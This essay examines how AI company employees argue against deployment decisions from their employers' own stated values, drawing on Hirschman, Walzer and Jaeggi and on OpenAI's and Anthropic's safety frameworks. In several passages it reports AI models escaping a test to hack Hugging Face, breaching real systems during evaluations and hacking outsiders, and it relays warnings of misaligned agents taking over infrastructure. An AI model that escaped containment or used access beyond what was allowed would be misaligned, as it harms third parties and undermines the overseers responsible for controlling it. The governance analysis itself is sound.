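# How AI company staff challenge deployment decisions by their employers' own values

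## Deployment decisions and the insiders who can object

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish missions, principles and safety rules, and some of their own staff use those texts to argue against particular decisions. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans to release a new model on Thursday, and an engineer there knows that a test of its safeguards will not finish until the following week. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could do most human work) "benefits all of humanity". The engineer writes to her managers that releasing the model before the test ends does not fit that mission. She bases her argument entirely on OpenAI's stated purpose, without appealing to any outside standard.

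A deployment decision is a choice to put an AI system to use. The insiders who can object to one are current or former employees, contractors and board members who know things about the company that the public does not. Former employees count because they keep that knowledge after they leave.

### Four ways to put a system to use

Most people think of deployment as public release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing every step. OpenAI tied the release to stronger safeguards.

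Internal use means that a company's own staff use a model, whether or not outsiders have access to it. It is riskier than it sounds. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had given limited internal access to a model trained for long tasks, then cut off that access after seeing kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed.

Under a customer contract, a company supplies a system, often one already on sale, to a particular buyer for a particular purpose. Google's work on Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage, is probably the best-known example. The staff who opposed it objected to the buyer and the use, and had little problem with the software itself.

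A model can also do damage during a test if it can reach real systems, though companies do not usually call this deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced workloads that could run code or reach the internet, and introduced network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, later found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects the growing capability of the company's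 models with the risks of developing and testing them.

The companies' safety frameworks (documents that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each) cover these four kinds unevenly. OpenAI's applies to every frontier model it plans to release and to significant agents that only its own staff use. It seems to cover a contract for an existing model only if the contract changes the conditions of use so much that the earlier risk reports no longer fit, for instance by handing over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk from a model still in development, it picks a point at which to assess the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires deployment safeguards against misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, only for external deployment. Where a model might speed up AI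 research or evade human oversight, it also covers "high-risk internal deployments". So a person who objects to a contract or a test run may have much less text to cite than the engineer with her Thursday release, and may have to appeal to the mission instead.

### Who decides, and who can say no

OpenAI's published policy is unusually explicit about who decides. Staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders from different departments who can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and recommend changes. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members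 for one-year terms.

The Safety Advisory Group advises, but it also has the power to approve the threat models (the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm) and to decide whether a borderline model falls under the framework. Product leaders have no listed role, although the text does not stop the chief executive from designating one of them to make the decision.

Only the board can overrule the chief executive, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can also demand reports. In 2024 OpenAI announced that this committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The directors have real power to block a release, but they depend on management for much of their information, and the framework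 describes them as reviewing decisions that management makes.

The arrangement may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the document, The Free Press Journal reported. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which does the assessing. OpenAI denies this.

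Anthropic has changed its rules more often. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through eight versions since September 2023. An earlier version provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, whom staff could anonymously notify of suspected breaches. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and that officer made the final decision together, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose part of the board and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

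The February 2026 rewrite gave the board and the Trust a stronger power, though only in special cases. Their approval is required when Anthropic's reasons for going ahead rest partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation). Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), but neither of these April powers lets it veto an ordinary release. Anthropic also made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though this doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

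Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), and can presumably also refuse them. The AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, only offers perspectives and recommendations on long-term questions.

A third body, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, is co-chaired by the chief operating officer and evaluates research, projects and collaborations (*Responsibility & Safety*). Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it implements safeguards. Neither description makes clear whether the council can stop a launch. The company's safety framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before an external deployment of a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels,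 but does not name that function. A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), criticizes the governance section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

The specialists most likely to share an ordinary employee's worry about a deployment can usually question it and give advice, and can sometimes delay it. To stop it, she will probably have to persuade senior people who are also responsible for the company's revenue and schedule.

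### What insiders know, and what ties them to the company

Insiders can learn about a deployment while there is still time to change it. OpenAI staff may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The public gets an account of major deployments, but OpenAI may redact it to protect intellectual property or safety. Internal uses and test runs can stay out of public view until the company chooses to publish something about them. Staff also know things that seldom reach any report, such as which test somebody cut short or who argued unsuccessfully against the launch date.

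Insiders' knowledge is incomplete. An engineer may know her own project in detail but very little about the safeguards another team has built around it. Shared alarm among colleagues doesn't prove that they are right. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. The message is decent evidence that the worry was circulating among staff before outsiders heard it. But the article draws on about a dozen employees at several companies, so it can't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

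Several things make it costly for such people to speak. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar stakes, and an employee of a private company generally has to wait for a stock-market listing, or a sale that the company permits, to turn them into cash. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list within the next year. An employee who forces a delay, or starts a public quarrel, could be hurting the value of her own savings just before she can use them. Staff also sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover the test results and launch plans she would need to show an outsider to make her case. (Some companies have asked for further promises when people leave.)

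Unlike the other ties, belief in the mission can lead staff either to object or to keep quiet. Many safety researchers joined an AI company thinking that the technology was dangerous and that careful people should build it. They have strong reason to object when the company looks careless, but also a reason to keep quiet if slowing their employer would only help a less careful rival. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger wrote as a serving safety researcher at Anthropic that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade.

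### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how firms, organisations and states find out that they are getting worse. People who notice the decline can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by speaking up, which he called voice. Hirschman wrote mostly about customers, members and citizens, and later writers applied the scheme to employees.

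Hirschman's claim that easy exit can weaken voice began with a puzzle about the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. An economist would expect competition to force an improvement. Hirschman explained that the customers who cared most about good service were the ones who switched to lorries. Because the railway could draw on public money, the lost fares did it little harm, and the people who would have complained loudest were gone.

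Hirschman's reasoning applies fairly well to AI companies. A safety researcher with offers from other laboratories can leave a company she distrusts instead of arguing with it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and by the same reasoning their departure may have left OpenAI with fewer people inclined to argue, though there is no way to test this.

Hirschman argued that voice works better when the speaker could leave, since managers can safely ignore a critic who never will. He wanted people to be able to leave but hesitate to do so, and loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them hesitate. A loyal member puts off leaving and, if she thinks she has some influence, uses the time to push for change. Loyalty can also go wrong. Writing about officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government, Hirschman described how an administration can turn a known critic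 into its designated devil's advocate, whose objections everybody expects and discounts.

The book's discussion of organisations whose output affects everyone fits AI especially closely. Someone who leaves such an organisation still has to live with its output, whereas a customer who gives up on a bad brand of car is done with it. Hirschman thought such a person might stay on to prevent the worst, and might feel more bound to stay as things deteriorated. A researcher who believes that a model could cause mass deaths is in that position, because resigning would not protect her from it. She could therefore go on believing for a very long time that she can do more good from inside, whether or not that is true.

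The events of September 2026 only partly support Hirschman's scheme. After Coxon left, staff kept objecting from inside the companies, at least at first. Six people told the reporters that AI workers were pressing top executives for a pause in development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked them to consider both whether to leave and "how to use your leverage in staying". The most likely explanation for the difference is that resigning and publicly giving reasons combines exit with voice, whereas Hirschman's railway customers left quietly, one by one.

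### Dissent, technical disagreement and leaks

Staff at these companies often disagree, but most of their disagreements are not dissent. Two evaluators may differ over whether a test drew out everything a model can do. More testing can often settle that, and neither thinks the company is doing anything wrong. The disagreement becomes dissent when one of them thinks the company should not deploy the model, or should not deploy it on the planned terms, and tries to change the decision.

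In practice, the line between a technical dispute and a dispute over a company's promises is blurry, because many of the promises depend on measurements. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level without sufficient safeguards, but it uses "holistic judgment" as well as test scores to decide whether a model has reached that level. A dispute that looks purely technical can therefore determine whether a promise applies.

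Leaking for gain is easier to distinguish from dissent, at least in clear cases. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Someone who sells secrets isn't trying to change the employer's decision and would usually prefer that the employer never found out about the leak. A dissenter who goes outside the company wants the decision to change and normally needs to disclose only what shows the problem. A sincere critic may also stand to gain, for example from a book, so what the person disclosed, and to whom, is a better guide than guesses about character.

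For models that reach its critical levels for misuse, Google DeepMind recommends a security standard with added protection against insider threats, which may include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks on staff with sensitive access. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they may also catch an employee who is collecting evidence for a regulator, because a security team watching for unusual downloads cannot see the motives behind them.

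## Judging a company by its own values

The engineer who wants OpenAI to postpone its Thursday release is making an internal critique, because she judges the decision by values OpenAI itself has published or given to staff. A colleague who wanted OpenAI to wait until governments had signed a treaty on AI would be making an external critique, because OpenAI has never accepted that standard.

A critique is internal if it judges a company by the company's own values and external if it uses another standard, wherever the critic works. Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic, but his charge that the companies were gambling with people's lives would apply equally to a company that had never published any principles. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, works outside Anthropic but argues from its values. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in AI capability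 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Calvin later listed things Anthropic had done that he thought fitted badly with its image, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list and Amodei's long reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Employees who appeal to their company's own values don't have to persuade managers to accept those values. Managers have already endorsed them, often in print, so they can only dispute what the values require.

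A charge of hypocrisy is different again, because it concerns people's sincerity. In Liron Shapira's interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls calling Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, a "sellout" because, in her view, nobody serious about safety could work there. Whether or not that charge is fair, it doesn't help Anthropic decide which release to hold back. The engineer can accept that her managers sincerely believe in the mission and still think they have misjudged what it requires this week. The remedies also differ, because a company can stop being hypocritical by withdrawing the promise, which would leave the model just as dangerous.

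### Immanent critique and the connected critic

Immanent critique is more demanding than internal critique in the tradition that runs from Hegel through Marx to the Frankfurt School (the German social theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno). People often use the two terms as synonyms. In the introduction to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel described a mind that tests its beliefs against its own standard of knowledge and has to revise both when they don't match. Marx found this kind of contradiction in the labour market. A worker is the employer's equal in law and is free to refuse any particular contract, but he has to sell his labour to somebody because he owns nothing else to live on. He would still have to do so even if employers honoured every contract.

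The Berlin philosopher Rahel Jaeggi distinguishes internal from immanent critique in *Critique of Forms of Life* (English translation 2018). On her account, an internal critic argues that a group has drifted from its norms and should return to them. This is little help when the norms are bad or members disagree about what they mean. An immanent critic starts from norms that a practice can't do without and looks for a contradiction that the practice itself keeps producing. Better behaviour won't remove such a contradiction, so both the practice and the norms have to change. Jaeggi judges the change by whether it solves the problem that prompted it, and treats the process as a kind of learning.

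At an AI company, an internal critic asks her managers to finish the safety test before the launch. An immanent critic would say that the company needs a different mission, because a company that tries to make a race careful by winning it will always be tempted to cut tests short. Most staff objections are internal, probably because a manager can grant them. A manager can do little in the short term about a flaw in the company's mission.

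Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, defended critics who argue from their own society's values. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) he contrasted two biblical prophets. Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, a foreign city, without appealing to anything in its people's traditions. When Amos condemns the rich of Israel for trampling on the poor, he reminds them of a covenant they already claim to honour. Walzer called critics like Amos "connected". They argue as members of a society about what its shared commitments mean, so the people they criticise have reason to listen.

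Walzer, drawing on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, also explained why such critics can usually find something to criticize. People with power have to justify it to everyone else, so they appeal to ideals they don't fully live up to. AI companies do this when they hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Those recruits will feel they have a special right to object if Anthropic later drops the practice, and it's hard to say they are wrong.

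The standard objection to Walzer is that a connected critic shares the group's blind spots. He answered, roughly, that a community's ideals usually give the critic enough grounds to condemn its conduct, and that the critic needs only a little distance. That seems right for a nation that has argued over its ideals for centuries, but a company five or ten years old has a less developed set of ideals, many of them written by its chief executive.

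### The argument and where it can fail

Written out, an internal critique of a deployment decision is short:

1. The company holds value V.
2. V, rightly read, rules out decision D.
3. So the company should not do D.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that V is worth acting on, which critics tend to leave unstated. Without that premise, they have shown only an inconsistency.

The company may deny that it holds V. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a dispute of this kind. A critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An impression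 is weak evidence, since the company can say that it never made the promise. Anthropic's 2023 essay on its strategy, *Core views on AI safety*, gives the critic stronger evidence. It says that Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but prioritised safety research over release, and began deploying Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. So Anthropic did once treat its effect on the public frontier as a reason to wait, though it did not promise to keep doing so.

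Vagueness weakens the second premise most. The engineer thinks that benefiting all of humanity means finishing the test. A product manager can reply that every week of delay keeps a useful tool from people who need it, and the mission statement supports both views equally well. They can make some progress by looking for more specific text and by checking what reasons the company gave for adopting the value and how it applied the value last time. If OpenAI delayed an earlier model for a similar unfinished test, the manager has to explain what has changed.

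A company's values also conflict with each other. Amodei writes that failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". To show that Anthropic's values rule out a deployment, a critic needs to argue that recklessness is the larger danger in that case, as well as citing the warning about speed.

An internal critique can be well argued and still reach a bad conclusion, because the company's value may itself be mistaken. OpenAI began with a strong commitment to openness, but in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company now thought its original view of openness had been wrong. An employee who had used the old principle to demand that OpenAI publish every model would have made a good internal critique, but for a policy that OpenAI later came to regard as dangerous.

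Amodei's response to Calvin's list shows how a company answers such criticism in practice. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei said that the computing deals and several other items were ordinary business and predated his call for slower progress, in effect denying that they broke any value Anthropic held at the time. He defended changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility, which weighs one value against another. He also agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better, including the draft bill. Getting the chief executive to concede a third of the complaints would be a good result for an internal critic, though a concession after the event can't stop the decision.

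### The doctrine behind the releases

An employee who objects to a particular release soon hears a general argument for releasing frontier models. The argument is roughly that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be at the frontier, building some of the most capable models in the world. To stay there they need revenue, and to earn it they need to release models. The last step is the claim that this release's benefits outweigh its risks.

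In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It adds that commercial success is central to its mission. Altman's 2023 post puts less weight on the company's good character and more on gradual change. He argued that a series of releases, each somewhat stronger than the last, gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets OpenAI learn from what goes wrong.

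The first three premises would support almost any release. Only the fourth is about a particular release, so the engineer with the unfinished test will probably make the most progress by focusing on it. But the other three affect how much benefit of the doubt her managers give the launch.

In September 2026, most insiders who spoke publicly made only brief comments. The Irish Times reported that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down". Several of the more detailed objections come from outsiders who read the companies' texts closely, and any employee can use these objections.

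### Powerful AI is coming anyway

The most serious objection to the premise that AI is coming anyway is that companies can make it true by believing it. In an invented example, three companies each keep building if they think the chance that their rivals will go ahead regardless is above 60 per cent, and stop otherwise. If all three start at 80 per cent, they all build, and each becomes more certain as it watches the others. If all three start at 40 per cent, they all stop, and what each sees the others do again supports its initial belief. The technology and the companies' values are the same in both cases. A company therefore can't treat its rivals' progress as independent proof that AI was coming anyway, because its own progress is part of the reason for theirs.

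The objection assumes that the companies would rather stop together than race. A company that would go ahead even if its rivals stopped, for the money or the glory, isn't relying on the premise about rivals, so changing its beliefs about them would achieve nothing. Leaders say they would prefer to slow down together. Altman told an employee meeting in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, according to two people who attended. In a blog post that June, described in a To Vima article, Anthropic wrote that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing". Such statements are easy to make, but they make it harder for either company to tell its staff that coordination is unrealistic.

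The companies reply that one firm can't escape the race by itself. Two people told the reporters that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Chinese developers also have competitive models. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. He also thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

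Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, nobody knows whether a pause is feasible until somebody tries to arrange one. The companies' reply answers an employee who wants her company to stop alone, but it is a much weaker answer to one who asks what the company has done to make a joint slowdown possible.

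Even if powerful AI is coming anyway, a company can make it arrive sooner. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). An Anthropic employee can argue that if an extra year reduces risk that much, a model that brings the date six months closer does serious harm, and the company should count that harm when deciding whether to release it.

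Altman addressed the point about timing in his 2023 post. He thought an early start with slow progress was probably safest, because the world would not yet have built up spare computing power that a sudden breakthrough could exploit. The argument had some force while chips were scarce. But in 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would help create the surplus he had warned about. Staff could cite OpenAI's own post when objecting to that plan.

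### Careful developers should be at the frontier

In *Core views*, Anthropic based its case for this premise mainly on the needs of research. It expected many of the most serious dangers to appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from its own judgments of how well responses follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

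These are good reasons to give safety researchers access to very capable models, but weaker reasons to try to build the most capable model in the world or to sell it. Amodei weakens them further in his September essay by describing current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. An employee could fairly ask why safety research then needs the next model so soon. Anthropic can answer that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. This is true and was part of the original argument, but it supports studying each new model however quickly or slowly new models are built.

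Amodei's main argument is now about influence. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market forces push its rivals to copy them. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, and an employee who doubts it should take it seriously. But the evidence is one participant's account of his own success, and nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

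Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic had earlier taken a harder line, commenting after companies signed a White House accord on AI that "you can't do safety from second place". This comment was one of the three items on Calvin's list that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled better. An internal critic can use the footnote to argue that if second place gives Anthropic most of its influence and less of the acceleration, then the company's own account of its purpose might favour second place.

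Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead draws other companies into both the race for safety practices and the race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Andy Matuschak, in a published note on *Core views*, complained that the essay didn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei has since answered the complaint about why they would pay attention with his account of the race to the top. On the effect of being ahead, he grants that there is a "real tension" and that Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly. He replied to Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier.

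The premise depends on how much effectiveness is gained and how much speed is lost, and Amodei's argument for it rests on experience. My guess would be no better than that of an employee, who has access to more of the facts.

### Staying there takes revenue

Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and a private company has to earn or raise the money. Anthropic says in its constitution that commercial success lets it do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

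A company can need revenue without needing it from this release, on this date, from this customer. The best evidence is in Amodei's reply to Calvin. He said that Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. He also listed biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Amodei offered these as proof of good faith, and they may well be, but they also show that Anthropic can give up a good deal of money and still be at the frontier. An employee whose manager says the company can't wait can cite the Mythos delay in reply.

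Amodei could reply that a company can make such sacrifices only because it earns so much elsewhere, and that it has to choose them carefully. That is reasonable, but he would then be arguing about how much a sacrifice would cost the company rather than whether the company has a choice, and staff could ask him for the amount.

Matuschak also objected that *Core views* doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. He wanted an extended justification for any claim that they would resist those incentives. The constitution acknowledges commercial pressure, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because people who hold shares in a company are poor judges of how much revenue its mission requires.

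### This release gains more than it risks

*Core views* contains a sentence that is very useful to an internal critic. Anthropic describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should develop or deploy it. Anthropic warns that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concludes that it should always act on the assumption that it may be in a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not".

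A strict reading puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to release a model. It also weakens the usual evidence, because people would see a clean record with earlier models whether or not the worst case were true. A defender of the release can point to the word "may". Acting as though a scenario is possible requires caution and a readiness to stop, but it doesn't require a company to treat the worst case as certain, which would rule out building anything. The text probably supports the defender on that point. But the critic still has good reason to ask what evidence the company has, and whether anyone would call it sufficient if the launch date were not so close.

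In his 2023 post arguing for gradual release, Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. An employee can argue that the attack on Hugging Face shifted the balance, and OpenAI can reply that it did change its plans afterwards. Altman didn't specify what event or measurement would count as a shift, so each side can claim to be following his post.

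The engineer is proposing a delay until the following week, so her managers should compare the benefits of releasing the model those few days earlier with the harm the unfinished test can be expected to prevent. That expected harm is the chance that the test finds a fault, multiplied by the harm avoided if it does. Managers tend instead to compare releasing a model with never releasing it, which favours releasing almost any useful product. If the test has a 2 per cent chance of finding a fault, to take an invented figure, the delay is worthwhile whenever the harm avoided would be more than fifty times the benefits lost by waiting.

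The company collects and interprets most of the evidence. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that this was another item the company could have handled better. In his September essay, he admits that Anthropic's long public reports are limited because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

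### Leaders who turn the doctrine on themselves

Amodei's September essay is partly an internal critique. He says that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit, but that the past few months have convinced him this was not enough. He says AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also fears that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could within 6 to 12 months take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

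He proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to begin setting voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

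In the essay, Amodei still thinks that careful companies should be at the frontier, but he no longer thinks that their care makes the speed of development acceptable. He says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. People who called for a pause then will find this self-serving, but it is at least the right kind of reason, because he explains what has changed and what a company would do with the time.

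In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe AI is possible, or how he would find out if it weren't. An employee would have the same trouble, because she couldn't invoke the promise until the leadership already agreed with her that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. Lifland describes a trial 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new model for AI research, and a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training. His group estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians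 from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the second figure is slightly too low. Even so, both delays look short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Amodei reports that work on outside evaluation has begun, while Mowshowitz says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic concedes in its constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure, and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. It says that competition, limited time and immature science shape its efforts, but that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

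This makes the simplest internal critique less effective, because an employee who says the company isn't behaving as a wise civilisation would is telling her managers something they have already published. But that admission also gives her a better argument. If only bad conditions justify Anthropic's conduct, Anthropic has a duty to help change those conditions and to avoid making them worse. She can ask whether any given release adds to the competition that the company gives as its excuse.

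Immanent critique in Jaeggi's sense goes a little further. Anthropic competes to make AI development careful, but its competing is one of the things that make careful development difficult. If this contradiction comes from the strategy itself, Anthropic can't fix it by keeping its promises more faithfully, and would have to give up the idea that a company in the race can make the race safe. Amodei has moved some way towards this view. In his November essay he asks for legislation and, as Mowshowitz quotes him, says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", but he has not concluded that Anthropic should leave the frontier. Whether the contradiction is built into the strategy depends on unsettled facts, above all whether governments will impose limits on every company.

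### Whether Claude counts as an internal critic

Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, including the passage about a wiser civilisation, and invites it to "explore, question, and challenge anything" in the document. Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with its strategy, or doesn't want to work for it at all. It also says it already collects feedback on the constitution from current models. Claude may also refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would.

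If a critique counts as internal solely because of the standard it applies, then a model's written objection to a release, argued from Anthropic's mission, is an internal critique, like Calvin's list. A reader can check the argument without settling whether Claude believes it or has a mind. Writing on this subject normally uses "insider" for employees and board members, and Claude is neither. Anthropic also notes that Claude differs from an employee in its rights, pay and consent to the work.

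It is hard to know how much weight to give what Claude writes about its constitution. Anthropic's training shapes Claude's outputs, so agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right. Disagreement is more informative, but it can also result from training that encourages a model to object. Anthropic also wants Claude to express disagreement only through channels that its overseers would endorse, and never to resist correction by deception or sabotage. This restriction is sensible because nobody can yet verify a model's values. Claude can still object, which Hirschman calls "voice", and decline a task, but it cannot leave, which he calls "exit".

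*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes a modest test of whether Claude's voice counts. Anthropic would always consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, before changing the document, and would say so publicly if it overrode either of them. Other people worry that Claude could gain too much authority. In posts collected in Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?*, an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon described Anthropic as an organisation that Claude already helps to run, and guessed that Claude would come to help screen applicants and write performance reviews. Askell rejected his description of this as worship, though she agreed that a wider variety of AI characters would probably be good. If Roon's guess is right, Anthropic employees who argue about Claude may one day have been hired partly on its judgement.

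## What AI companies have promised, and how promises are revised

An employee who wants to argue from her company's values needs a text that states them. A useful text is precise enough that people who disagree about a decision can still agree on whether the text forbids it. It lets staff check, with the access they have, whether the company is keeping its word. It requires a particular person to act, with some consequence for not acting. It is also hard to amend, because a rule that the chief executive can quickly rewrite does little to stop an imminent launch.

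| Kind of stated value | Precise? | Can staff check it? | Does it bind anyone? | Hard to amend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | No, it usually supports both sides | Hardly | Only where it is also the legal purpose | Not very, unless it is also the legal purpose |
| Principles | Sometimes: a ban on a named use is clear, a general aim isn't | Partly | No | No, leaders can publish a new list |
| Safety framework | Fairly | Mostly, through test results and internal reports | Partly: named officers have duties but also interpret the rules | Somewhat: Anthropic's needs board approval |
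| One-off promise | Sometimes, if it includes a number | Only if the company shares the figures | Rarely | No, it can lapse without any edit |
| Legal purpose | No | Hardly | Yes, the directors, though few people can sue | Yes, it takes a shareholder vote |

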